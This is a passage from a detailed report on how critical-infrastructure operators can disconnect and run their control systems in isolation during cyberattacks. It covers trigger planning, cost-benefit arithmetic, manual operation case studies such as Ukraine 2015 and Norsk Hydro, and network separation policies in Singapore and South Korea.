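4. It cuts the lower-priority connections to other utilities' control networks. It might give up a neighbour's maintenance schedule, for example, and keep the data it needs to balance supply and demand.
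5. It isolates OT completely. Dispatch orders no longer arrive electronically, so the control room has to take them by phone or radio, if those still work.

The steps cut only data links, so electricity keeps flowing between the company's lines and its neighbours', but the neighbours lose the company's readings. The directorate therefore wants operators to work out with their partners beforehand how they will manage without the links. The company also needs to have built the separation points where staff can make each cut.

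### Choosing the triggers

The directorate wants operators to choose their own trigger for each step in advance and link it to their incident response plan. A power company might end remote work when the government warns that hackers are targeting its sector, and cut its office connections when it finds malware on an office computer. It might isolate completely if controller settings change without explanation, or if a war begins.

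Triggers that depend only on a company's own alarms can fail. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by CISA staff on organisations that had requested them. At one, they broke into several workstations, gained higher privileges across the network and moved on to other systems, and the security team never noticed. A graduated plan would not have helped, because nobody would have known to start it. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first intrusion attempt. A warning from the government or a neighbouring utility can trigger a disconnection even when a company's own monitoring has missed the intruder.

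### Testing the plan and keeping it in force

In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, the CISA control-systems expert Matthew Rogers agrees with the directorate that operators have to test the whole system, but he suggests starting small, for example by checking whether employees can reach each other by backup methods during an outage. Such backups matter because phone networks can fail, as in July 2026, when a nationwide failure at the Australian telephone company Telstra interrupted calls, data and emergency calls for millions of users.

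The directorate also tells operators to keep a secure copy of the plan on paper, because staff could not open a copy on an office server after cutting the office connections or after ransomware had encrypted it. The paper copy should be locked away, since an attacker could use it to learn which links matter most. In a crisis, many operators will want the same repair specialists, fuel and treatment chemicals at once, so the directorate advises checking beforehand that support contracts promise priority.

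After disconnecting, staff have to make sure that nobody reconnects the networks by mistake. They can set their equipment to log every change in the routes it uses and to raise an alert if a test message crosses between the networks. These checks have to continue for as long as the isolation lasts, and they have to run inside the control network because the disconnection also cuts off outside monitoring services.

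Reconnecting is also risky. Machines that have missed three months of security updates would go back online with flaws that attackers have had all that time to study. An operator can reduce the risk by updating the machines first, then restoring connections one at a time, starting with the most necessary.

### Why three months

Hutchison says the Australian Signals Directorate's target of three months in isolation is meant to force harder planning. A business might manage without its billing system for a week or two and suffer little, she says, but three months would do real damage. Preparing for three months therefore makes a company solve problems it could ignore if it prepared for only two weeks. Being able to operate in isolation for that long would also give a business time to make longer-term plans if a conflict dragged on or its office network took longer to restore.

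The directorate uses the number for planning and doesn't derive it from data on how long attacks last. A classified exercise gives some support for its scale. In December 2024, more than 200 people from 70 organisations simulated a prolonged cyber conflict at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. MITRE (2025) concluded that the US should prepare for conflicts lasting weeks to months.

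CISA launched its own version of CI Fortify in May 2026, modelled on advice Australia published the year before. The agency asks operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and describes this as an emergency planning goal for the next few years. It tells them to assume that their phone, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable in a conflict. Acting director Nick Andersen says in CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* that services should still reach critical customers after an operator disconnects its office network, its vendors and outside telecommunications equipment.

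A power company short of capacity can supply a military base and cut off other customers, and a railway can carry one cargo before another. Andersen points out that water systems aren't designed to favour particular customers. A hospital usually draws from the same main as the houses around it, so the utility may have to keep the whole main under pressure to supply the hospital, and its minimum service can be close to its normal service.

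CISA is assessing individual companies to test how well operators can disconnect in an emergency. The assessments began as a pilot. CISA's regional offices are central to the work, but they have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The agency has permission to hire 329 people, and Andersen says the regional teams are a high priority.

### When disconnecting is worth the cost

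Suppose an alarm suggests that attackers are about to disrupt a plant. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss if the attack succeeds, *e* the share of that loss that disconnecting would prevent, and *C* the cost of disconnecting. If the operator stays connected, the expected loss is *qL*. If the operator disconnects, it pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *q*(1 − *e*)*L*. Disconnecting is the cheaper choice when

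*C* + *q*(1 − *e*)*L* < *qL*,

which simplifies to *q* × *L* × *e* > *C*.

With *C* at $2 million, *L* at $100 million and *e* at 0.6, the threshold is 2 / (100 × 0.6), or about 3.3 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that even a weak alarm can justify disconnecting. At the threshold, 29 of every 30 disconnections would be responses to false alarms. Thirty disconnections would cost $60 million, and the one made during a real attack would save $60 million.

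Even if the company breaks even, the manager who orders the disconnections may end up worse off. The first 29 would interrupt the business with no visible benefit. Even the thirtieth, which stops a real attack, might look like a false alarm, because an attack stopped early may leave little evidence. After ten false alarms, staff may start looking for reasons to ignore the next one.

The company also doesn't bear all the costs. If customers would suffer $80 million of the $100 million loss, the company's own threshold rises to about 17 percent, and it will stay connected through alarms that would justify disconnecting for society as a whole. Disconnecting can also harm customers. In July 2026 CAF Bank, which serves charities, suspended its online services because of a flaw in another company's software. Charities then could not pay their staff, according to Plumb (2026), *CISA unveils a six-step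 blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*. An operator that leaves such harm out of *C* will disconnect too readily.

Most alarms are false because serious attacks are rare. Suppose a plant faces one serious attack in ten years, and its monitoring detects 90 percent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred. Over ten years, it would raise about 37 false alarms for 0.9 real ones, so *q* would be about 2.4 percent, which is below the threshold. A second, independent check that confirms 90 percent of real alarms and only 10 percent of false ones would raise *q* to about 18 percent. For a suspicious login, that check could be a phone call to the engineer whose password was used.

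A graduated plan helps because the operator can weigh each step separately. The table divides the same $2 million and the same 60 percent among the five steps. This split is invented and assumes that the early steps are cheap and close the most common routes.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra share of loss prevented | Chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End remote work access | $20,000 | 20% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
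| End remote access on site | $80,000 | 10% | 0.8% (1 in 125) |
| Cut office connections | $400,000 | 20% | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Cut lower-priority links to other utilities | $300,000 | 4% | 7.5% (1 in 13) |
| Isolate completely | $1.2 million | 6% | 20% (1 in 5) |

An operator that could only disconnect everything at once would break even on an alarm with a 3.3 percent chance of being real. With the graduated plan, the operator would respond to the same alarm by cutting only the office connections. It would pay $500,000 to prevent half the loss, for an average net gain of about $1.2 million. Most false alarms would then require some engineers to drive to work, and the company could count them as drills.

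When to cut each link depends on where the attack comes from. If intruders are likely to arrive through a neighbouring utility, the threshold for cutting links to other utilities should be much lower, and those links might have to be cut first.

### Hours to attack, an hour to decide

An operator who waits can investigate and estimate *q* with more certainty, but *e* shrinks as the attack proceeds, so there may be little left to save by the time there is proof. If an hour's delay cuts *e* from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold doubles to 6.7 percent.

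AI tools make delays in disconnecting more harmful. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI agents through a break-in. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (control of powerful accounts) in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, though International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this was the fastest case, not an average. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

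Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also counts approval chains among the hardest gaps to close. If four managers must approve in turn and each needs 20 minutes to answer the phone and agree, the company loses 80 minutes before anyone disconnects the system.

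MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA's alert of 30 November advises organisations to name the people who may contain an attack. In a graduated plan, a shift supervisor could end remote access without approval, even at night, while full isolation would still need a senior manager's approval. Software could also end remote access automatically, since staff can restore it within minutes after a false alarm. Automatic full isolation is more dangerous, because an attacker could set off the alarm to isolate the plant.

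The three-hour figure probably overstates how quickly a well-run plant must disconnect. It measures access to a network, and an attacker who wants to damage machinery still has to reach the control equipment and understand the process. For now, the AI tools used by Roth's fast attackers also sacrifice stealth for speed, so a plant that monitors its network has a fair chance of noticing them. Volt Typhoon's hackers, who stayed hidden for years, are a worse problem for any plan that depends on detecting the attack first.

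### Intruders who are already inside

Disconnecting doesn't remove what an intruder has already installed. Duncan Greatwood of Xage, which sells security products, rightly told Infosecurity Magazine that without control inside the network, "isolation on its own is not enough". Industroyer 2, malware that attackers aimed at a Ukrainian substation in 2022, already contained the exact values for its target. Such malware can act on a timer without further instructions, and its makers could program it to act when it loses contact with them.

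CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate accept this, and both pair isolation with recovery. The directorate wants operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely, including when an attack triggers after isolation or when they are unsure they have removed an intruder. For a pump controller, this would mean wiping or replacing the device, reinstalling its firmware and settings from offline copies that staff have already tested, and checking that it works before it controls a pump again. The operator also needs spare controllers nearby, since a supplier may be unreachable.

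Isolation makes rebuilding safer, because an intruder could otherwise return through the same connection and infect the clean machines. CISA (2026) lists safe rebuilding as one reason to isolate systems physically.

The hard part of recovery is finding a clean copy to restore. If an intruder has been present for five years, even a three-year-old backup may contain the malware. An operator can get original firmware from the maker and compare the controller's settings with engineering drawings, but a small utility may have no drawings that match what its contractors installed. CISA's guidance on recovery is also less advanced than its guidance on isolation. In September 2026 the agency was still collecting results from its assessments to turn into recovery advice, and in October Andersen said a programme of practice exercises was about to launch.

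### Colonial Pipeline

The May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline shows what happens when a company has to disconnect and can't keep operating. After ransomware infected its office computers, Colonial stopped its control systems as a precaution. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the shutdown of the 8,850-kilometre pipeline caused a week of fuel shortages on the US East Coast.

Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief executive, told a Senate committee that staff had shut down the whole pipeline a little over an hour after an employee found the ransom note. By Roth's measure that is a normal time for such a decision. A faster one would not have kept the fuel moving, because Colonial had no tested way to run the pipeline while cut off from its offices. Disconnecting therefore meant losing the whole service, which is the outcome it should prevent.

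As far as investigators could tell, the attackers never reached the pipeline controls, so the shutdown was a response to a false alarm, but Colonial's managers could not know that at the time. A burst fuel pipeline could kill people, so with a large *L* and an uncertain *q*, stopping may have been reasonable. The company's mistake was failing to prepare a less disruptive option in the years before.

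To keep pumping after cutting its office connections, Colonial would have needed enough separation to be confident that the ransomware could not spread to its pipeline controls, and a way to record whose fuel went where without its billing system. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), CISA's plan is meant to let essential services continue during an emergency instead of shutting down completely.

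Operators can sometimes keep a service going without a rehearsed plan. According to iTnews, Ukrainian engineers improvised during the Russian attacks of 2015 and 2016, isolating substations by hand while the attacks were under way. They could restore power because crews still knew how to work the breakers on site.

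## Running by hand when the network is off

The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand had switchgear that still worked without a computer. Many plants have similar equipment, but the staff may not have used it for years, and some newer installations lack it.

### What manual operation takes

A pump's control panel often has a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto". In "auto" the PLC controls when the pump runs. In "hand" the switch should feed the motor starter directly, so that the pump runs whatever the PLC does. Some installers instead wire the switch into the PLC as an input, so a broken or hijacked PLC can stop "hand" from working. A utility can check which wiring it has by switching off the PLC and trying to start the pump in "hand".

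The person at the switch also needs a gauge that works without the network, and has to know the order of steps, such as which valve to open before starting the pump. A printed procedure helps if it matches the current piping. Staff at a pump and at its distant tank need vehicles, fuel and keys, as well as radios to coordinate if the phones are down. They also need spare parts because an attacker may have ruined the electronics needed for normal operation.

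### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian distribution companies. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The companies took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand, and power was back everywhere within six hours.

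The attackers had tried to stop operators from restoring power. They corrupted the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the breakers, wiped computers, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting outages. Workers at the substations could still close the breakers by hand.

Manual operation lasted much longer than the blackout. Two months later the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews at the companies, describes them as running under "constrained operations". *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the companies didn't trust their networks enough to go back to remote operation.

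Running substations by hand for months takes many people. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs, so 50 substations would need 210 people. The Ukrainian companies probably needed fewer because, according to SANS, they staffed only the substations that required it. A company that has cut its field crews to a few dozen people could perhaps close all the breakers in an evening but be unable to watch them for months.

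The attack was also a fairly easy test of running by hand. Temperatures were mild for December, and the areas affected were used to power cuts. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which SANS wrote with the US electricity industry's threat-sharing centre, E-ISAC, rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. It suggests that the attackers chose these companies partly because their systems were automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely. But the companies still had the crews and hand controls to recover.

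SANS and E-ISAC expect later attackers to go further, by damaging equipment or cutting the communications that crews rely on. They recommend counting the spare devices needed to restore control, setting up alternative communications, and preparing to run parts of the grid as separate "islands" until the rest of the grid recovers. CISA adds that emergency plans should assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. Staff following such a plan would disconnect the controller before touching the machine, because the controller might otherwise reopen a breaker they had just closed.

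### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Ransomware locked thousands of computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019, and the company shut down its network to stop the spread. Many of the machines could still run, but the staff no longer had the orders they needed to know what to make.

Hydro said four of its five business areas kept producing at close to normal rates with manual workarounds. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, depended most on individual orders, making aluminium parts for more than 30,000 customers, and was the slowest to recover. Its output fell to about half the normal level in the first days after the attack and reached 70 to 80 percent after eight days, although *Update on cyber attack March 27* puts Extruded Solutions' Building Systems unit at only 20 percent.

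Much of the recovery depended on paper records and luck. A sales manager in Belgium had printed the entire order book a few hours before anyone noticed the attack, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. A German plant had a printed list of its 16,000 spare parts because its emergency plan called for one. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how salespeople at another plant, who had no sales work to do, put on safety gear and carried printed orders to the factory floor. Retired employees who remembered the old paper system volunteered to come back, according to Briggs (2019), *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*.

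Hydro put the total cost at around 800 million kroner (roughly $90 million at the time). Briggs gives $71 million, which probably reflects an earlier estimate. The output figures come from Hydro, and Briggs wrote for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, so both had reasons to tell a success story. Even so, a company with 35,000 employees and 170 plants kept most of its production going. It could use office staff as extra workers, which a town with two water operators cannot do.

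### Hospitals on paper, 2024

Ascension, which ran about 140 US hospitals, detected a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024 and lost access to its electronic health records. Staff wrote orders and charts on paper, and some hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. The company had restored the records across its network by 14 June.

Hospitals have paper procedures for computer failures, but mostly plan for outages lasting hours or days. Electronic records also provide safety checks that paper charts don't, such as warnings about drug interactions and excessive doses. A nurse in Wichita told reporters that he had nearly given a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. The hospitals stayed open with fewer checks on mistakes, and the risk grew as the same tired staff kept working without them.

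### Two operators and six unstaffed sites

In September 2024 Arkansas City, Kansas, a town of about 12,000 people, switched its water treatment plant to manual operation after a cyberattack, and the water kept flowing. Manual operation is easier at one staffed plant than at wells, tanks and pumps scattered around a town.

Suppose a water utility had six operators before automation and now has two. It has a treatment plant and six unstaffed sites. With the network off, someone has to visit each site to read the gauges and start or stop the pumps. The figures are illustrative:

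- A visit takes 40 minutes including the drive, so a round of all six sites takes 4 hours.
- Testing the water and handling chemicals at the plant takes another 4 hours a day.
- Repairs take 12 hours a week and need both people, which makes 24 working hours.

The water stored in the tanks determines how often the operators must make their rounds. If the tanks hold 200,000 gallons above the firefighting reserve and the town uses 25,000 gallons an hour, the water lasts 8 hours without pumping. The operators must therefore make three rounds a day, one of them at night. The work comes to 7 × (3 × 4 + 4) + 24 = 136 hours a week, or 68 hours for each of the two operators.

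How long they could keep that up depends on how much fatigue is acceptable. The NRC limits workers in safety-related jobs at nuclear plants to 72 hours in any week and, under one of its options, to an average of 54 hours a week over six weeks. The rule doesn't apply to water utilities, but it is a reasonable yardstick. If both operators worked 40 hours a week before the emergency, three weeks at 68 hours would bring their six-week average to the 54-hour limit.

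| Time between visits | Total work per week | Hours each, six people | Hours each, two people | How long two people last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 80 hours | 13 | 40 | Indefinitely |
| 12 hours | 108 hours | 18 | 54 | Indefinitely, with no margin |
| 8 hours | 136 hours | 23 | 68 | 3 weeks |
| 6 hours | 164 hours | 27 | 82 | 6 days |

Six people could handle any of these schedules. Two people on the 8-hour schedule could not work safely for anywhere near the three months that the Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to plan for. If one of them fell ill, the other would have 16 hours of routine work every day, plus any repairs.

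Hiring four more people is the obvious remedy but the least affordable one. A cheaper approach, based on the table, is to lengthen the time between visits. If the town stopped watering lawns and halved its water use, the tanks would last 16 hours and two rounds a day would be enough. A simple pressure switch at the pump could lengthen the time further. Pressure in the pipe rises with the water level in the tank, so the switch can start the pump when the pressure drops and stop it when the tank is full. With such switches at every site, one visit a day might be enough, and two people could continue indefinitely. For a small utility, local automatic control without a network is often a better goal than running everything by hand.

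The utility can also keep a list of retired operators and agree to share staff with the next town. Neighbours would be less help if an attack hit the whole region, because they would need their own people.

### A "Day Without Internet"

The numbers in that example are guesses, and most small utilities would have to guess too. A utility could measure its own by running the "Day Without Internet" drill that the Institute for Security and Technology suggests, though the outline by the institute's volunteers doesn't explain how to run it. The volunteers argue that advice written for large companies' office networks doesn't suit operators that mainly need to keep a service running, and that these operators may do better to remove connections or add engineering than to buy more security products. They planned to publish guidance after their sprint ended on 10 December 2026.

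For the utility above, a sensible drill might begin on a quiet weekday with a second crew standing by. Staff would unplug the modems and leave the SCADA screens running where only a safety observer can see them. The operators would start and stop every pump by hand, time each drive between sites, and record the tank levels. By evening they would know how long a round takes, how fast the tanks empty, and whether they are missing keys to any of the padlocks.

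A one-day drill doesn't test fatigue or reveal services that fail only in the second week. A utility could repeat the drill over a weekend once it has fixed the first day's problems. An operator who opens the wrong valve during a drill may burst a pipe or let pressure drop far enough for dirty water to seep into the mains. Even so, drills are worthwhile because they let the utility find faults, such as a seized valve, before an attack.

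### Keeping non-digital controls

After the Ukrainian attack, US senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. They argued that the blackout could have been worse if Ukraine had not still relied on manual technology. Congress included the measure in the defence bill for 2020, which became law in December 2019. The measure set up a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories to work with volunteer energy companies on ways to isolate their most critical systems, including analogue and non-digital controls.

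The act's main public results were documents. A task force of officials, companies and laboratories classified the types of security weakness in control systems, and in June 2022 the Energy Department published the *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*, which the act had asked for. The strategy encourages engineers to consider cyberattacks when they design equipment, much as they already consider fires or mechanical failure. It doesn't require any utility to keep a hand switch, so the act changed the advice engineers receive more than the equipment in substations.

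Idaho National Laboratory has developed a more demanding method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Steffenson says researchers there have argued for more than a decade for redesigning critical systems to suit the threats they face. The method has four phases. Here they are for a hypothetical water utility:

1. Managers and engineers list the worst things an attacker could do through the control system, and score them by harm, duration and cost. They decide that the worst would be losing all three main pumps at once, because replacements would take months.
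2. They trace everything the pumps depend on. The list includes the PLC and its program, the contractor who wrote it, the contractor's computers and the power supply.
3. They plan the attack themselves. Each start heats a large motor, so an intruder could burn out the pumps by restarting them over and over. The intruder would need the PLC program, which is on the contractor's server, and one working login.
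4. They change the design so that this plan fails. An electromechanical timer in each starter refuses to restart the motor for ten minutes, whatever the PLC commands. The utility also buys a spare motor and asks the contractor to take the program off the server.

The method concentrates money on a few disasters and covers only those the team thinks of. The third phase needs people who understand both pumps and hacking, and a small utility would probably have to borrow them. The timer protects the motors but doesn't keep the water running, since an intruder could still leave the pumps off. The utility would still need someone to go to the pumping station and turn the switch to "hand".

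Dubber and Lazar make a broader case for manual overrides, paper copies of critical records and manual signalling. Their reason is that if AI agents spread across many networks, operators might never be sure they had removed every copy. They want systems that staff can isolate and run locally when the network is down or untrustworthy, rather than a wholesale return to manual operation. They blame the shortage of such systems on cost and misplaced confidence in outer defences.

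### What people cannot do by hand

Balancing a large power grid is the clearest case. Generation has to match demand at every moment, and any difference changes the speed of the generators and so the grid's frequency, which is 60 cycles per second in North America. Suppose the spinning machines store enough energy to carry the full load for 4 seconds, and a power station supplying 3 percent of the load fails. The frequency then begins to fall at

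60 × 0.03 / (2 × 4) = 0.225 cycles per second, every second.

In much of North America, automatic relays start cutting off customers when grid frequency falls to around 59.5 hertz. Without any response, the frequency would reach that level in about 2.2 seconds, too fast for any dispatcher to react.

Governors, the devices that quickly adjust each generator when its speed changes, work locally, so they keep working after an operator disconnects the station from outside networks. But the grid loses the central computer that sends corrections to power stations every few seconds. A dispatcher doing that job by phone would need 100 minutes to call 50 stations at two minutes each. The grid might still operate that way for a while with plenty of spare capacity and some customers cut off, but it would be less stable and more expensive.

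Splitting the grid into islands makes balancing harder. A 600-megawatt power station is 3 percent of a 20,000-megawatt grid but 30 percent of a 2,000-megawatt island. If the island's generators store the same 4 seconds' worth of energy, losing that station would lower the frequency to 59.5 hertz in about 0.2 seconds. The Ukrainian recovery doesn't show that people could manage this, because the attack hit local distribution companies and balancing continued on the national grid.

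Some tasks are simple but too frequent to do by hand. In a modern water plant that filters through membranes, each bank of filters may need a reverse flush every half hour. Ten banks with six valve movements per flush would require 2,880 movements a day, or one every 30 seconds. Operators at an older plant, where sand filters need washing once a day or so, could work the valves by hand.

Railways can go back to written permissions and hand signals, but each train then has to wait for a person to confirm that the track ahead is clear, so far fewer trains run. Hospital staff can write prescriptions on paper, but they have no manual substitute for a CT scanner, because a computer has to calculate its images.

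## What isolation costs, and who can pay for it or require it

An operator that isolates its systems pays people to work valves by hand, buys some equipment twice, loses remote help and runs older software. It bears these costs even if no attack ever comes. Few people have measured them, and the best published figures come from US agencies that had to estimate what their own rules would cost.

### What an operator pays for

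An isolated plant needs its own servers, clock, backups and spare controllers, and sometimes a private line to another site. In January 2025, two US agencies had to consider the cost of a milder measure, network segmentation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a rule on patient data, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), which estimated that segmentation would take an average organisation 4.5 hours of a security analyst's time, worth about $540. Eleven days later, the US Coast Guard issued a rule for ports and ships, *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), which gave no figure for segmentation. Old equipment is harder to segment, and the Coast Guard didn't know what state most sites were in.

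The HHS figure counts only labour and is an average across 1.8 million organisations, most of them doctors' offices and contractors, so it is of little use to a hospital with thousands of devices. The Coast Guard priced the plans, drills, logins and tests that its rule also requires. It estimated that these would cost the owner of one port facility with 74 employees about $73,000 in the second year, excluding network segmentation. PolicyRisk's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) puts the Coast Guard's estimate for the whole rule at about $1.2 billion, which also excludes segmentation.

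The main cost of losing remote access is labour. Hammer writes that remote links let a crew of two run a plant that used to need six. At the Coast Guard's estimate of $60.34 an hour for a port worker, including benefits, one full-time job costs about $125,000 a year, so four extra people would cost about $500,000. That is 50 cents a year per household for a utility serving a million households, but $250 for a town of 2,000 households. Water operators may earn less than port workers, and local automatic controls could replace some of the extra staff, but the cost per customer would still be far higher in the small town.

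Vendors often maintain systems remotely under a warranty or service contract, according to the Coast Guard. An operator who ends that access may have to renegotiate the contract and pay for on-site visits. An operator who keeps it has to monitor it, which companies told the Coast Guard could take an extra employee. The agency thought most operators wouldn't need one, but couldn't estimate how many hours the monitoring would take.

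The Coast Guard also couldn't estimate the cost of late patches. Updating control equipment sometimes means stopping it, and the agency had no data on how often. In *Critical industries need to know how to isolate, rather than ignore*, Grove (2026) adds that a disconnected system loses some of its view of outside threats. He works for Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for control networks, but his point is sound. Neither loss shows up in a budget, because it harms the operator only if someone carries in malware that an update would have stopped, or if the plant's staff miss an intruder whom an outside analyst would have spotted.

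Slower service is the best documented drawback of isolation, because Singapore and South Korea have tried network separation on a national scale. Both separated office computers, not PLCs. Unlike an office worker, a pump controller never needs the web, so the results probably overstate how much working time people would lose if a control network were isolated.

### Singapore's public servants and hospitals

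In June 2016 Singapore's government announced that it would end web access on public servants' work computers, about 100,000 machines (The Jakarta Post, *Singapore public servants' computers to have no Internet access next year*, 2016). Staff would browse on dedicated terminals or on their own phones and tablets, which had no access to government email. They would keep their work email and could reportedly forward messages to private accounts. The measure would therefore block attacks through the browser but not through email attachments. Some security experts quoted by The Japan Times (2016) expected it to reduce productivity and improve security only slightly.

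About a year after the change, civil servants anonymously described its effects in Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?*. In one department, 20 people shared two internet terminals. An employee elsewhere emailed spreadsheet formulas to himself because he couldn't copy them from one machine to another. Only a handful of people gave accounts, and most were unhappy, though one thought the inconvenience was worth it. GovTech, the government's technology agency, accepts that separation impeded productivity but gives no figure. About 126,000 public servants worked under the rule by 2020. If each lost ten minutes a day, the government would have lost the equivalent of about 2,600 full-time jobs.

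The rule didn't yet cover public hospitals when hackers broke into SingHealth, a large public healthcare group, in 2018. They entered through a front-end workstation and copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients and records of medicines dispensed to about 160,000, according to Computer Weekly. Technicians blocked the hackers' suspected control servers, reloaded machines with clean software and disabled the tool the hackers had used. The technicians then detected more malicious activity, and on 19 July the government decided to separate SingHealth from the internet, according to *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System*, a statement by Singapore's Ministry of Health. The official inquiry found no suspicious activity after 20 July, according to its summary, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2019).

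That is useful evidence that separation can help against an intruder who is already inside. But the separation followed ten days of other repairs, which may also have helped, and it came after the hackers had copied the records.

The government then extended separation to all public healthcare. The Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (January 2019) lists difficulties caused by separation in emergency care, checking prescriptions and booking appointments. Some hospitals without their own neurologists had relied on internet video to consult specialists about suspected strokes, where minutes matter. The health service had to provide a dedicated leased line to restore that link.

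The minister planned three levels of access. Some administrative staff would have no internet, most employees would use a separate device, and a smaller group, such as emergency doctors, would get a "virtual browser", in which a closely monitored server opens the web page and sends the user only a picture of it. OpenGov Asia later reported that the health service had given the browser to more than 75 percent of its 60,000 staff, so most staff had the access planned for a smaller group. Outside the browser and some dedicated wireless zones, work computers stayed cut off from the internet.

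Singapore's civil service made the same change. From November 2020, 108,000 public servants moved to remote browsing on their work laptops, while about 18,000 who handled classified information kept a separate device, according to The Straits Times' *Most S'pore public servants will have secure Internet access* (2020). GovTech's *Secure Internet Surfing* calls the original separation a "last-resort measure" from a time when the market had no mature alternative. GovTech was still offering remote browsing in 2026, with a filter that removes potentially harmful content from downloads. Because the barrier is now software, it has the same weakness as a firewall.

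### South Korea's financial firms

South Korea introduced its rule in 2013, after a cyberattack paralysed computers at several banks and broadcasters. The rule required financial firms to keep systems that handle customer and transaction data physically apart from machines with internet access, according to The Korea Herald's *FSC chief vows swift plan to ease network separation rules*. It is binding under Article 15 of the country's electronic finance regulations, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026).

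South Korea's network separation rule mostly burdened financial firms with extra equipment and inconvenience. Their staff could hardly use ordinary cloud programs for messaging, video meetings or shared documents. An IT company official says in ZDNet Korea's *금융권 AI 도입 막던 망분리 규제 완화…SaaS업계 '화색'* that firms wanting such tools had to build and maintain their own. His industry stands to gain from easing the rule, but regulators agree that it was a burden. After trials with cloud software, they reported less manual work, faster processing and lower upkeep, though without figures, according to 채's *금융회사·전자금융회사, 20일부터 SaaS에 망분리 예외 적용*. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026) reports that by January 2026, 32 firms had permission to run 85 cloud programs as exceptions.

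The commission, which regulates the industry, loosened the rule several times in 2026:

- In April it exempted cloud software for office work, on conditions set out in the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026). A state-backed security institute has to screen each program, firms must check their compliance every six months, and the exemption doesn't cover personal identification or credit data.
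- In May it decided to let firms use AI for security on their internal networks. It was responding to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities Permit Use of AI and SaaS for Security Purposes*. Ten large firms received temporary permission.
- In September it opened 15 more places and lowered the minimum size from 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff to 2 trillion won (roughly $1.4 billion) and 300 staff. Permission lasts one year, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026).
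- In November its chairman promised a plan by the first quarter of 2027 to lift the rule in stages, starting with the firms best able to manage the risk.

*Fighting AI with AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports the firms' argument that separation keeps them from using the outside AI tools they need to detect and counter AI-assisted attacks. Grove expects isolated plants to lose outside help in the same way, but the firms' industry has already experienced this loss for more than a decade.

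The November announcement followed 40 security incidents that 37 financial companies reported from 30 September to 3 November. The incidents exposed more than 473,000 records and led to the theft of at least 1 billion won (about $700,000). They don't show that network separation failed, because customer websites and apps have to face the internet and separation can't hide them. Some of the companies also deal in cryptocurrency, and regulators are only now planning to apply equivalent security rules to such businesses, according to HeadTopics' *금융위, AI 기반 보안체계 혁신 발표…망분리 규제 전면 해제 추진*. Two banks in the first trial group, Shinhan and Hana, also had breaches, but the Korea Times reports no connection between those breaches and the banks' exemptions.

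Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, says separation keeps intrusions from spreading to critical financial systems. He would keep it but match its strictness to the importance of each system, and he warns that each new outside connection gives hackers another way in. The regulators have accepted part of his argument. Firms no longer bound by the rule will have to meet strict substitute controls, and the commission is checking the outside connections of about 580 firms. Smaller firms will get a shared service that uses AI to search for their security weaknesses.

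South Korea plans to lift separation for its strongest firms first and keep it for the others, because a physical barrier protects firms that lack skilled defenders. The strongest infrastructure operators can isolate their systems most easily, because they can afford their own lines and servers.

### Six sectors compared

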